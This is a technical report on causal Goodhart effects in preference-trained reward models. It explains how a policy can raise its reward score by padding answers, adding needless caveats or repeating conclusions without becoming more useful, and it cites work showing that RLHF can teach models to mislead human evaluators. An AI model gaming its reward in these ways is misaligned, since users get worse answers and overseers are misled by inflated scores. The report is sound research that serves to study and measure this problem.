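# Causal Goodhart effects in preference-trained reward models

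## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Causal Goodhart occurs when directly raising a proxy fails to raise the goal it used to accompany. It can arise in AI systems that learn from human preferences. Developers ask people which of two behaviors they prefer, fit a *reward model* that predicts the choices, and then train the system, called the *policy*, to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly. Some features of behavior predict people's choices only because they usually occur alongside what people care about. For example, longer chatbot answers are often more thorough. A policy can therefore learn to score higher by writing longer answers without making them more useful.

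Researchers call this training method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Usually a programmer writes the rule that computes the reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg, where the rule would have to compute the reward from the robot's sensor readings. People can recognize a well-scrambled egg even if they could never write that rule.

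RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer training process. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it to imitate good answers, to satisfy human preferences, and to solve problems whose solutions a program can check. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

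### From comparisons to a reward model

Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare pairs of short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Each clip showed one to two seconds of a *trajectory*, the whole sequence of states a system passes through and actions it takes. The contractor picked the better clip, marked the two as equal, or declared them incomparable, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. A comparison took three to five seconds on average, and a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. With a chatbot, the labeler reads two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model scores each answer as a whole. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard, Lambert reports 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the optimization that followed.

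A comparison yields only a choice, and reinforcement learning needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives every item a score $r$ and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $A \succ B$ means that the labeler prefers $A$ to $B$. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Christiano and colleagues liken the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other. The score of a trajectory $\tau$ is the sum of the rewards for its steps,

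$$r(\tau) = \sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t),$$

with $s_t$ the state and $a_t$ the action at step $t$. *PrefO2O* (2026), a recent method for learning from preferences over trajectories, still uses this sum.

The reward model is a neural network that computes $r$. For a chatbot, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network's parameters to minimize the loss

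$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big),$$

where the sum runs over all labeled pairs, $y_w$ is the behavior the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the one the labeler rejected. The loss is small when the network assigns high probabilities to the choices that labelers made.

For example, suppose the network assigns rewards of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5 to the three steps of clip $A$, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to those of clip $B$. The totals are 2.0 and 1.0, so the predicted probability that a labeler prefers $A$ is $\sigma(1.0) \approx 0.73$. The pair adds $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss if the labeler chooses $A$, and $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$ if the labeler chooses $B$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the totals is proportional to the predicted probability of the choice the labeler did not make. That probability is 0.27 after a vote for $A$ and 0.73 after a vote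 for $B$, so the gradient is almost three times as large when the labeler makes the less expected choice.

Labelers also make mistakes, even when one clip is far better than the other. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. This lowers the 0.73 to $0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.05 \approx 0.71$ and keeps every prediction below 0.95.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change any prediction, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the fitting as logistic regression on reward differences, and the fitted model as a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device". The labels also don't record why the labelers chose as they did. Using any feature that helps predict the labels lowers the loss,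 whether or not the labelers cared about that feature.

### Optimizing the policy

The *reference policy* is the policy as it stands before anyone optimizes it against the reward model. Reinforcement learning changes its parameters: the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so that the quantity to maximize is

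$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

The expression on the right is the KL divergence. It is zero when the two policies give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as the new policy $\pi$ favors answers that the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ seldom gives. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert derives the exact solution:

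$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the reference policy gives one long answer and one short answer with equal probability, and the reward model scores the long one a point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the long answer 73 percent of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.11 nats. With $\beta = 0.5$, the share rises to 88 percent and the divergence to 0.33 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy almost never gives the short answer. A stronger KL penalty (a larger $\beta$) reduces the shift toward the long answer but does not reverse it.

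*Best-of-n sampling* does not change the model's parameters. The developer draws $n$ answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. In the example just given, this selects a long answer unless all $n$ draws are short, so the probability of a long answer is 75 percent for $n = 2$ and 94 percent for $n = 4$. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference policy is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. This bound is about 1.8 nats for 16 draws and 5.9 for a thousand, so the method moves away from the reference policy slowly as $n$ grows. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning typically moves much further from the reference policy.

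### Score, judgment and true value

The reward model's *score* is the number $r$. The labeler's *judgment* is what a person says when comparing two behaviors. The *true value*, $V$, is how good a behavior is by the standard the designers care about. A labeler in a hurry may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, so the judgment differs from the true value even if the reward model predicts the judgment perfectly. The labeler may also judge well while the reward model relies on a feature that is only correlated with good answers, in which case the score differs from the judgment when that correlation fails.

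In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) draw the same distinction in a causal diagram. The true reward and the labeler's noise and bias produce the preference labels, and the learned reward comes from those labels. In their experiments with simulated robots, they specified the true reward and generated labels from it, so they could grade the trained policy by the true reward. Nobody can do this for most of what people ask of a chatbot.

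Some language tasks have checkable answers, so correctness can be measured separately from the training reward and human approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measures all three and shows that they can diverge. In one experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for correctness itself. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the training had not improved the model's explanations, and evaluators who found them unconvincing tended to mark themselves unsure.

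A *correlate* is a feature that predicts judgments in the training data but does not itself improve behavior. Length is a familiar candidate. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) cites earlier work that found a bias toward verbosity in human feedback, and Lambert lists length bias among the known difficulties of RLHF. In the simplest case, thoroughness makes an answer both longer and better, but length alone does not improve it.

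### Seeing and doing

Five of the ten restaurants on a street have a queue outside at dinner time. Their food averages 8 points out of 10, and the food at the other five averages 5. A visitor who sees a queue is right to expect a good meal. But an owner who pays twenty people to queue outside an empty restaurant does not improve its food.

The visitor's expectation is a conditional average, $\mathbb{E}[V \mid \text{queue}] = 8$, where $V$ is the quality of the food. Judea Pearl introduced the notation $\mathbb{E}[V \mid do(\text{queue})]$ for the average that results from *making* a queue. If someone put paid queues outside all ten restaurants and left the kitchens alone, the food would still average 6.5 across the street, so $\mathbb{E}[V \mid do(\text{queue})] = 6.5$. Sending every queue away would also give 6.5.

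Let $L$ be the length of an answer. $\mathbb{E}[V \mid L]$ is the average true value of answers of length $L$. $\mathbb{E}[V \mid do(L)]$ is the average when someone sets the length to $L$ and leaves its usual causes, such as thoroughness, as they were. If longer answers are better only because they tend to be more thorough, $\mathbb{E}[V \mid L]$ rises with $L$ while $\mathbb{E}[V \mid do(L)]$ does not change.

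Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe reward modeling similarly, but they use different notation and take the label, rather than true value, as the outcome. They treat the answers a labeler sees as a treatment, as in a medical trial. A developer wants to know how preferences would change if someone altered a characteristic such as conciseness. Ordinary reward-model training learns associations among the answers that labelers happened to see, which match the effects of such a change only under assumptions about how the data were generated.

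### Goodhart's observation

Economists met this problem long before reward models existed. Around 1970, Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, and his colleagues found a fairly stable statistical relationship between the amount of money people held and incomes and interest rates. The Bank cited this finding as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank credit, since a stable relationship would let it steer the money supply through interest rates. After it lifted the controls in 1971, the broad measure of money grew far faster than the relationship predicted. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) attributes much of the breakdown to the policy change itself, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering better interest rates. He had also noticed that in most developed countries the relationship failed worst for whichever measure of money the central bank had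 chosen as its indicator.

In what he calls a jocular footnote for a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia, Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants, of which causal Goodhart is the one that depends on intervening on the measure. In one of its examples, a teacher changes students' grades, which raises the grades without teaching the students anything more. Length can work the same way in a chatbot. Among the answers that labelers compared, the longer ones tended to be more thorough, so the reward model learned to reward length. A policy trained against that model can lengthen its answers by restating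 the question, adding needless caveats and repeating its conclusion. Each added sentence raises the score but gives the reader more to read.

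## How a reward model comes to rely on a correlate

A reward model receives the whole text of an answer, so it could in principle score thoroughness and ignore length. Whether training produces such a model depends on how well the model can measure the features that influenced the labelers' choices, and on how often the comparisons include long, padded answers or short, thorough ones.

### The causal graph of a preference label

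In the causal graph of Tien and colleagues, the true reward and *labeler noise* $\eta$ produce the label. *Causal features* $x$ have arrows into the true reward, but *nuisance features* $z$ do not. Another version adds *unobserved features* $u$, which affect the true reward but are missing from the reward model's input.

In an answer that contains a short program, the clarity of the explanation would belong to $x$ and the length of the code comments to $z$. Whether the program works when the labeler runs it would belong to $u$, because the reward model receives only the text. If the labeler misreads the program's output, that error is part of $\eta$.

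The reward model's score is a function $r(x, z)$, which can depend on any feature that helps predict the labels. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore graph the fitted model with arrows from both causal and non-causal factors to the predicted reward. Length can affect the score even though it does not affect the true value.

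### Sources of the correlation

A nuisance feature can predict judgments because it shares a cause with something that matters. A careful writer checks facts and also tends to format the answer neatly, so neat formatting predicts accuracy. Similarly, a thorough writer tends to produce answers that are longer and have higher true value, so length predicts true value.

This doesn't yet explain why a reward model would give length any weight. If the model measured thoroughness perfectly, length would add nothing to its predictions. But thoroughness is hard to measure and length is easy. Let $C$ be thoroughness and $L$ length, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation $\rho$. Suppose that true value equals $C$ and that the model has only a noisy reading of it, $C + \delta$, where the error $\delta$ has variance $s^2$ and is independent of both features. A linear regression of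 true value on the noisy reading and on length gives them the weights

$$w_C = \frac{1-\rho^2}{1-\rho^2+s^2}, \qquad w_L = \frac{\rho\, s^2}{1-\rho^2+s^2}.$$

With $\rho = 0.8$ and $s^2 = 0.5$, the weights are 0.42 for the noisy reading and 0.47 for length, so length gets the larger weight although it has no effect on true value. More data would not help, since a regression with unlimited data reaches these same weights. Only a better reading of thoroughness would help, and $w_L$ falls to zero when $s^2 = 0$. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a similar case, in which content and length share a common cause and content is measured with noise. The regression gave length a weight of about 0.53, though its causal effect was set to zero in the simulation.

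An unobserved feature is the extreme case, in which $s^2$ grows without bound, the reading of $C$ becomes useless, and $w_L$ approaches $\rho$. Length then substitutes for thoroughness as far as the correlation between them allows. Tien and colleagues saw this kind of substitution when they hid the food from the reward model of a simulated feeding robot. The model gave more weight to a joint angle and to parts of the robot's action that had no bearing on the true reward.

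The way developers generate trajectories can also create a correlation. Tien and colleagues produced theirs by mixing random actions into the behavior of a well-trained robot, and nearly all the trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front. In front of the face, the distance from spoon to mouth and the signed difference between their positions rise and fall together. They differ only behind the patient's head, where the data had few examples. The reward model learned the signed difference instead of the distance. The spoon's position matters to the task, so deleting irrelevant features from the input would not have prevented this error.

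Something similar can happen with text. If developers draw half of their answers from a stronger language model that uses bulleted lists more often, lists will predict judgments even if no labeler cares about them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train several popular reward models. When only one answer had list formatting, labelers chose it 65.5 percent of the time. This figure alone doesn't show whether they liked the lists or whether the better answers had lists more often.

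### What the comparisons would have to satisfy

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which the association between answers and judgments equals a causal effect. Let $J(x; y, y')$ be the judgment a person would give if shown prompt $x$ with answers $y$ and $y'$, equal to 1 if the person would prefer $y$ and 0 otherwise. Everyone has such a *potential judgment* for every possible comparison, but the data contain only the few that people actually made. The developer wants

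$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(x; y, y')\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[J \mid X = x,\, Y = y,\, Y' = y'\big].$$

The left side is the average judgment if the whole population saw this comparison. The right side is the average among the people who did see it.

*Consistency* means that the recorded label is the person's potential judgment for the comparison on the screen. It fails if, for example, the label also depends on the person's previous comparison.

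*Unconfoundedness* means that labelers' potential judgments are independent of which comparisons they get. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of a chatbot whose users include medical experts. The experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like them more than other users would. As a result, jargon looks better in the data than it would to the average user. Assigning prompts to labelers at random removes the problem. If users write their own prompts, the developer has to record their expertise and estimate preferences within each group.

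*Positivity*, or overlap, means that every comparison has some chance of appearing in the data. Together the three conditions give the equation above. Unconfoundedness makes the people who saw a comparison representative of everyone, positivity ensures that some people saw it, and consistency means that their recorded labels match their potential judgments.

Positivity is unrealistic for whole texts because almost all possible answers are missing from any dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two weaker conditions. *Latent sufficiency* means that a limited set of features captures everything about a prompt and an answer that affects the reward. *Latent positivity* means that every combination of those features has some chance of appearing. A reward model can then score an unseen answer by using comparisons that involve the same features.

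The combinations have to include features of the prompt, since the best length for a summary differs from the best length for a story. Some combinations are rare by nature. Complete answers usually need elaboration, so few answers are both complete and succinct. Questions about work tend to get formal replies, so the reward model has few informal ones from which to learn whether people would mind them.

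In practice, a reward model has to learn the relevant features from the text, and it may leave out one that matters or include one that is merely correlated with it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe their conditions as sufficient rather than necessary, so a reward model can succeed without meeting all of them, for instance by learning from several differently collected datasets. Even when all the conditions hold, they identify effects on labelers' judgments, so if labelers misjudge true value, the reward model will learn their mistakes.

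### Features that rarely come apart

A reward model can have access to every feature the labeler used and still weight them wrongly. Suppose the reward is $\alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha) z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are two features of an answer and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If one answer in a pair scores higher on both features, it gets the higher reward for any $\alpha$, so the model predicts the label correctly even with the wrong weights. Only pairs in which each answer scores higher on one feature can show that $\alpha$ is wrong.

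If the differences follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar calculate the share of such pairs as

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

Half of all pairs are informative in this way when $\rho = 0$, but only 14 percent are when $\rho = 0.9$. Suppose $z_1$ is length, $z_2$ is thoroughness, and labelers care only about thoroughness, so that $\alpha = 0$. At $\rho = 0.9$, a model that scores only length still predicts 86 percent of error-free judgments. All the evidence against that model is in the remaining 14 percent, and random labeling mistakes make that evidence harder to use.

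Neural networks may also learn a simple correlate before they learn a complicated cause. Tien and colleagues gave the reward model all the information it needed in a simulated scratching task, but the robot's performance rose sharply only after they added an explicit indicator of a successful scratch. They suspect that before the change, the model relied on simpler correlations involving just a few variables.

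Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of overlap on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot answers scored on several qualities. They used the scores for truthfulness and instruction-following, each from 0 to 5, and computed the reward as one quarter of the first plus three quarters of the second. In each comparison, they labeled the answer with the higher reward as preferred, breaking ties at random. They built four training sets of 15,000 comparisons each from the same pool of answers. The sets differed in how strongly the difference in truthfulness between two answers correlated with the difference in instruction-following. The reward model was a small neural network that took a fixed language model's representation of the text as input and never received the quality scores.

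They then tested each model on new comparisons with the same correlation as its training data, and on comparisons with a correlation of −0.8, where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, qualities opposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

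The opposed comparisons are harder even for a model trained on data where the two qualities are uncorrelated, probably because the qualities partly cancel and leave a smaller difference in reward. The effect of training correlation is therefore the change down each column, where accuracy falls by 1.7 points on familiar comparisons and by 6.7 points on opposed ones. The two qualities have a correlation of 0.63 across UltraFeedback, so the third row is close to what a developer would get from the unmodified dataset.

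Both qualities affect the reward in this experiment, so neither is a correlate in the strict sense, but the models weight them incorrectly. If one answer is one point better than another at following instructions and two points less truthful, its true reward is higher by $0.75 - 0.5 = 0.25$, but a model that weights the qualities equally would score it 0.5 lower. A model that relies on a pure correlate makes the same error with a quality whose true weight is zero. The experiment kept the language model's representation fixed, and training the whole network might change the size of the effect.

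### When labelers write their own prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied confounding with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons. In one part, labelers judged which answer was more helpful, mostly on requests for assistance. In the other, they tried to draw out harmful behavior and judged which answer was less harmful. The labeler's objective is therefore correlated with the type of prompt. An earlier team had added artificial labels that judge each comparison by the other objective, which made it possible to break this correlation.

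Kobalczyk and van der Schaar made six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, with equal numbers for each objective. The prompt type matched the objective half the time in the first set, as it would by chance, and every time in the last, as in the original data. Every model received the applicable objective. The base model took it as an extra input. A second model had a shared representation of the text and a separate output for each objective. A third, "adversarial" model added a penalty whenever the objective could be predicted from that representation. The table shows accuracy on mismatched comparisons, such as a helpfulness judgment on a prompt meant to draw out harm.

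| Matching prompts in training | Base | Separate outputs | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

On matched comparisons, accuracy rose over the same range, from 60.9 to 64.1 percent for the base model and from 66.3 to 68.4 percent for the adversarial one. A developer who tested only on data like the training set would see accuracy improve. The adversarial design helped considerably while some mismatched examples remained. When none remained, it did slightly worse than the base model, as expected if the data no longer contain the information needed to separate prompt type from objective.

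A weakness of the study is that its labels were artificial and did not come from people's judgments. The models were also trained with information that ordinary reward models lack, because developers seldom know what a user was trying to achieve when choosing between two answers.

### Correlates in the history

Adding information about the past to a model's input can make overlap worse. The best evidence comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings of a good driver, the light predicts braking very well, so a policy can learn to brake when the light is on. This is useless on the road, where the light comes on only after the policy brakes.

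Sequential behavior produces many such correlates. The previous state and action influence everything in the current observation, and they also predict the current action, since a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago. De Haan and colleagues tested this by printing the previous action as a small number on the screen of Atari games. In Pong, the policy that received the number predicted the expert's actions on new recordings more accurately than a policy without it, but scored lower when it played. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

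De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment by other researchers in a realistic driving game. A policy that received the car's past positions had a lower prediction error on held-out recordings than one that did not (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99), but when driving, it covered about half the distance and had roughly twice as many collisions.

A reward model that scores each step separately and adds up the scores can use the past only if the current state records it. Other designs take in the history directly. *Preference Transformer* (2023) computes each step's reward from the trajectory up to that point and each step's weight from the whole clip, then predicts the human's choice from the weighted sum. Access to the history lets the model represent judgments that depend on the order of events, but it also lets the model use elapsed time, repeated actions and other features that usually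 accompany success. By analogy with imitation learning, one would expect the model to come to rely on some of these correlates.

No published experiment appears to test this in a reward model that takes in whole trajectories and learns only from human comparisons of them. The closest evidence comes from robotics. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used 1,117 videos of real robots, including many failures, to test 27 systems that judge robot behavior. In successful demonstrations, progress and elapsed time increase together. The researchers labeled which task conditions held at each moment, so they could examine cases where time passed but the task went backwards, as when a robot knocks over the shelf it has just filled. When progress and elapsed time diverged, most of the systems that estimate progress tracked elapsed time.

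One of the systems, Robometer, learned partly from preferences between trajectories. It recognized 87 percent of the moments when the task advanced but 26 percent of those when it went backwards. It did better when the robot lost something it had already achieved, catching more than half of those cases, so it had not simply learned to reward the passage of time.

Smaller tests suggest the same thing. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) duplicated frames in videos of expert robots, which removes progress but keeps every image realistic. The reward from VIPER, a system that learns by predicting expert videos, went up. *RynnValue* (2026), which presents a model that estimates the time left until a task is complete, warns that a model can produce a smooth curve of progress from each frame's position in the sequence, whatever the frames show. The paper shuffles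 many of the training sequences to prevent this.

These results show that reward models can rely on features of history. They are weaker evidence that human comparisons cause this reliance, because most of the systems learned from demonstrations or timestamps, where the training signal itself ranks later as better.

### Testing reliance by rewriting an answer

Yang and colleagues require a reward model to satisfy *causal invariance*, which they formalize as statistical independence between the score and the non-causal factors. Taken literally, this condition is too strict. If longer answers are usually more thorough, a reward model that scores only thoroughness will still give longer answers higher scores on average. The useful test is to change only the length and see whether the score changes.

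Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed such a test. Their target is the average treatment effect of an attribute $W$, such as length, on the score:

$$\mathrm{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(Y(1)) - r(Y(0))\big],$$

where $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of the same answer with and without the attribute. The naive alternative is to compare the average score of answers that have the attribute with the average score of those that don't. This mixes the effect of the attribute with the effect of everything that accompanies it.

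Reber and colleagues ask a language model to rewrite each answer, changing only the attribute being studied, but the model also changes other things. GPT-4o, for example, corrects spelling mistakes while making an answer more positive. Comparing the rewards for the original and the rewrite would then include the effect of the corrected spelling in the estimated effect of tone.

Their solution is to rewrite the answer a second time, back to its original attribute value, and to compare the two rewrites. Write $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ for a rewrite of $y$ that sets the attribute to $w$. For an answer that starts with the attribute, the estimated effect is

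$$r\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big),$$

and for one that starts without it,

$$r\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big).$$

Both texts in each comparison have been through the language model, so both have corrected spelling. RATE averages these differences over the dataset.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 when rewritten to start with a consonant, and still −5.6 when rewritten again to start with a vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites shows no effect. Across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero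 as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

Another test replaced the reward model with a classifier of positive and negative reviews, whose scores should not depend on length. As the share of positive reviews that were long was raised from 50 to 100 percent, the naive estimate rose, the single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero, and the RATE estimate again stayed close to zero.

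Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models. The naive method gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. Reber and colleagues conclude that the "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artifact of naive measurement. If so, a developer could try to remove a dependence that barely exists. One of the models they examined had been designed to reduce length bias and other faults of an earlier model, and its improvement was smaller when measured with RATE than with the naive method.

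The method is unbiased if the rewriter's unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of everything else. The first condition is doubtful for length, because lengthening an answer tends to add information and shortening it tends to remove some. In one example, an answer listing the advantages of solid-state drives scored 0.134. The longer rewrite scored 0.174 and the shortened version of that rewrite 0.163, so the estimated effect of length drops from 0.040 with one rewrite to 0.010 with two. But the longer version also explained the listed points, and the double rewrite can't separate the effect of that information from the effect of length. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the instruction partly defines the attribute, and that someone has to read the rewrites to judge their quality.

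Length can also affect scores in tasks with a clear standard of correctness. *CoLD* (2025) examines process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution, and reports that these scores depend on a step's length as well as its correctness.

Testing only the reward model doesn't show whether people share its preferences, so Bharadwaj and colleagues combined RATE's double rewrite with human judgments. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs. Across the five features, the correlation between how much of a feature an answer had and whether it was preferred was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people.

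The tested reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15 percent for list formatting. People therefore largely share the models' strong preference for lists, and the models' preference for jargon and vagueness is better evidence of reliance on a correlate. For length, preference models chose the wordier version about 60 percent of the time, a fairly mild tendency that is consistent with the small effects Reber and colleagues found.

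Neither study examines what happens when a policy is trained against the reward model. Reber and colleagues note that it is still unclear how a reward model's measured sensitivity to an attribute affects the behavior of a policy optimized against its score.

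## What changes when a policy raises the correlate directly

A policy trained to give longer answers can do so by being more thorough or by padding. An example with a few normally distributed quantities shows how much the score can differ from the true value.

### Selecting long answers and padding short ones

Take a single prompt. Each answer to it has an amount of useful content $Q$ and an amount of padding $E$, which are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Zero stands for the average amount, so a negative $E$ means less padding than usual. Length and true value are

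$$L = Q + E, \qquad V = Q - 0.2L.$$

Readers benefit from the content, and each unit of length costs them 0.2 in reading time.

Content and padding contribute equally to the variation in length, so an answer one unit longer than average has, on average, half a unit more content. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid L] = 0.5L - 0.2L = 0.3L.$$

To keep labelers' mistakes out of the example, suppose a developer fits the reward model directly to true value by least squares, with length as the only input. The model's score is then $r = 0.3L$, which is the best possible prediction from length alone and has a correlation of 0.51 with true value.

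Suppose the developer now wants answers of length 2. One method is to draw many answers from the reference policy and keep those with $L = 2$. On average they have one unit of content and one of padding, so their expected true value is $1 - 0.4 = +0.6$, exactly as the score predicts. The other method is to take every answer and add or remove padding until its length is 2. Average content stays at 0, so the expected true value is $-0.4$, although the score is still 0.6. In the notation for seeing and doing,

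$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid L = 2] = 0.6, \qquad \mathbb{E}[V \mid do(L = 2)] = -0.4.$$

Best-of-n sampling belongs with the first method. The longest of 4 answers has an expected true value of 0.44, and the longest of 16 has 0.75. In both cases the average score equals the average true value.

### Optimizing with a KL penalty

The developer now optimizes the policy with a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 0.3$. At the exact optimum, each answer's probability is its reference probability multiplied by $e^{0.3L/0.3} = e^{Q}e^{E}$ and rescaled. Multiplying a standard normal density by $e^{Q}$ and rescaling moves its mean from 0 to 1 and leaves its variance unchanged, because $-Q^2/2 + Q = -(Q-1)^2/2 + 1/2$. The same happens to $E$. The average answer gains one unit of content and one of padding, so score and true value both rise by 0.6.

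Suppose instead that training can change only the padding. This could happen if the policy has no more information about the subject to add but can still repeat itself. Moving the mean of $E$ by $\delta$ raises the average score by $0.3\delta$ and produces a KL divergence of $\delta^2/2$, so the best $\delta$ maximizes $0.3\delta - 0.15\delta^2$, which again gives $\delta = 1$.

| | Content | Padding | KL divergence | Score | True value |
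|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | +1 | +1 | 1.0 nats | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Padding only | 0 | +1 | 0.5 nats | +0.3 | −0.2 |

Both rows use the same reward model and penalty. The policy that can only pad stays closer to the reference policy than the other policy does, but it still does worse than the reference policy by the standard the developer cares about.

### Reweighting answers by their score

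The exact optimum avoids this failure for a reason that does not depend on normal distributions or length. The derivation below is this report's own, but it starts from the standard formula for the optimum.

Let a new policy multiply the probability of each answer by some function $w$ of its score:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, w(r(y))\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y).$$

All answers with score $s$ receive the same factor $w(s)/Z$. Within that group the factor cancels:

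$$\pi(y \mid r = s) = \frac{w(s)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\sum_{y':\, r(y') = s} w(s)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid r = s).$$

It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V \mid r = s] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[V \mid r = s].$$

Reweighting answers by score changes how often each score occurs, but not the average true value of answers with a given score. The KL-penalized optimum reweights the reference policy in proportion to $w(s) = e^{s/\beta}$. Best-of-n sampling also reweights by score, because an answer's chance of winning depends only on where its score ranks among the reference policy's scores. If average true value rises with the score under the reference policy, both methods raise average true value.

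Selection can also do harm if true value does not keep rising with the score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer has the highest score. Suppose the reference policy gives the three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, for an average acceptability of 0.74. Under the exact optimum, the average rises to 0.81 at $\beta = 0.1$, drops to 0.69 at $\beta = 0.01$, and approaches 0.4 as the penalty disappears. The average falls even though each answer's value stays the same, because optimization shifts probability to a rare answer that the reward model scored too high from the start.

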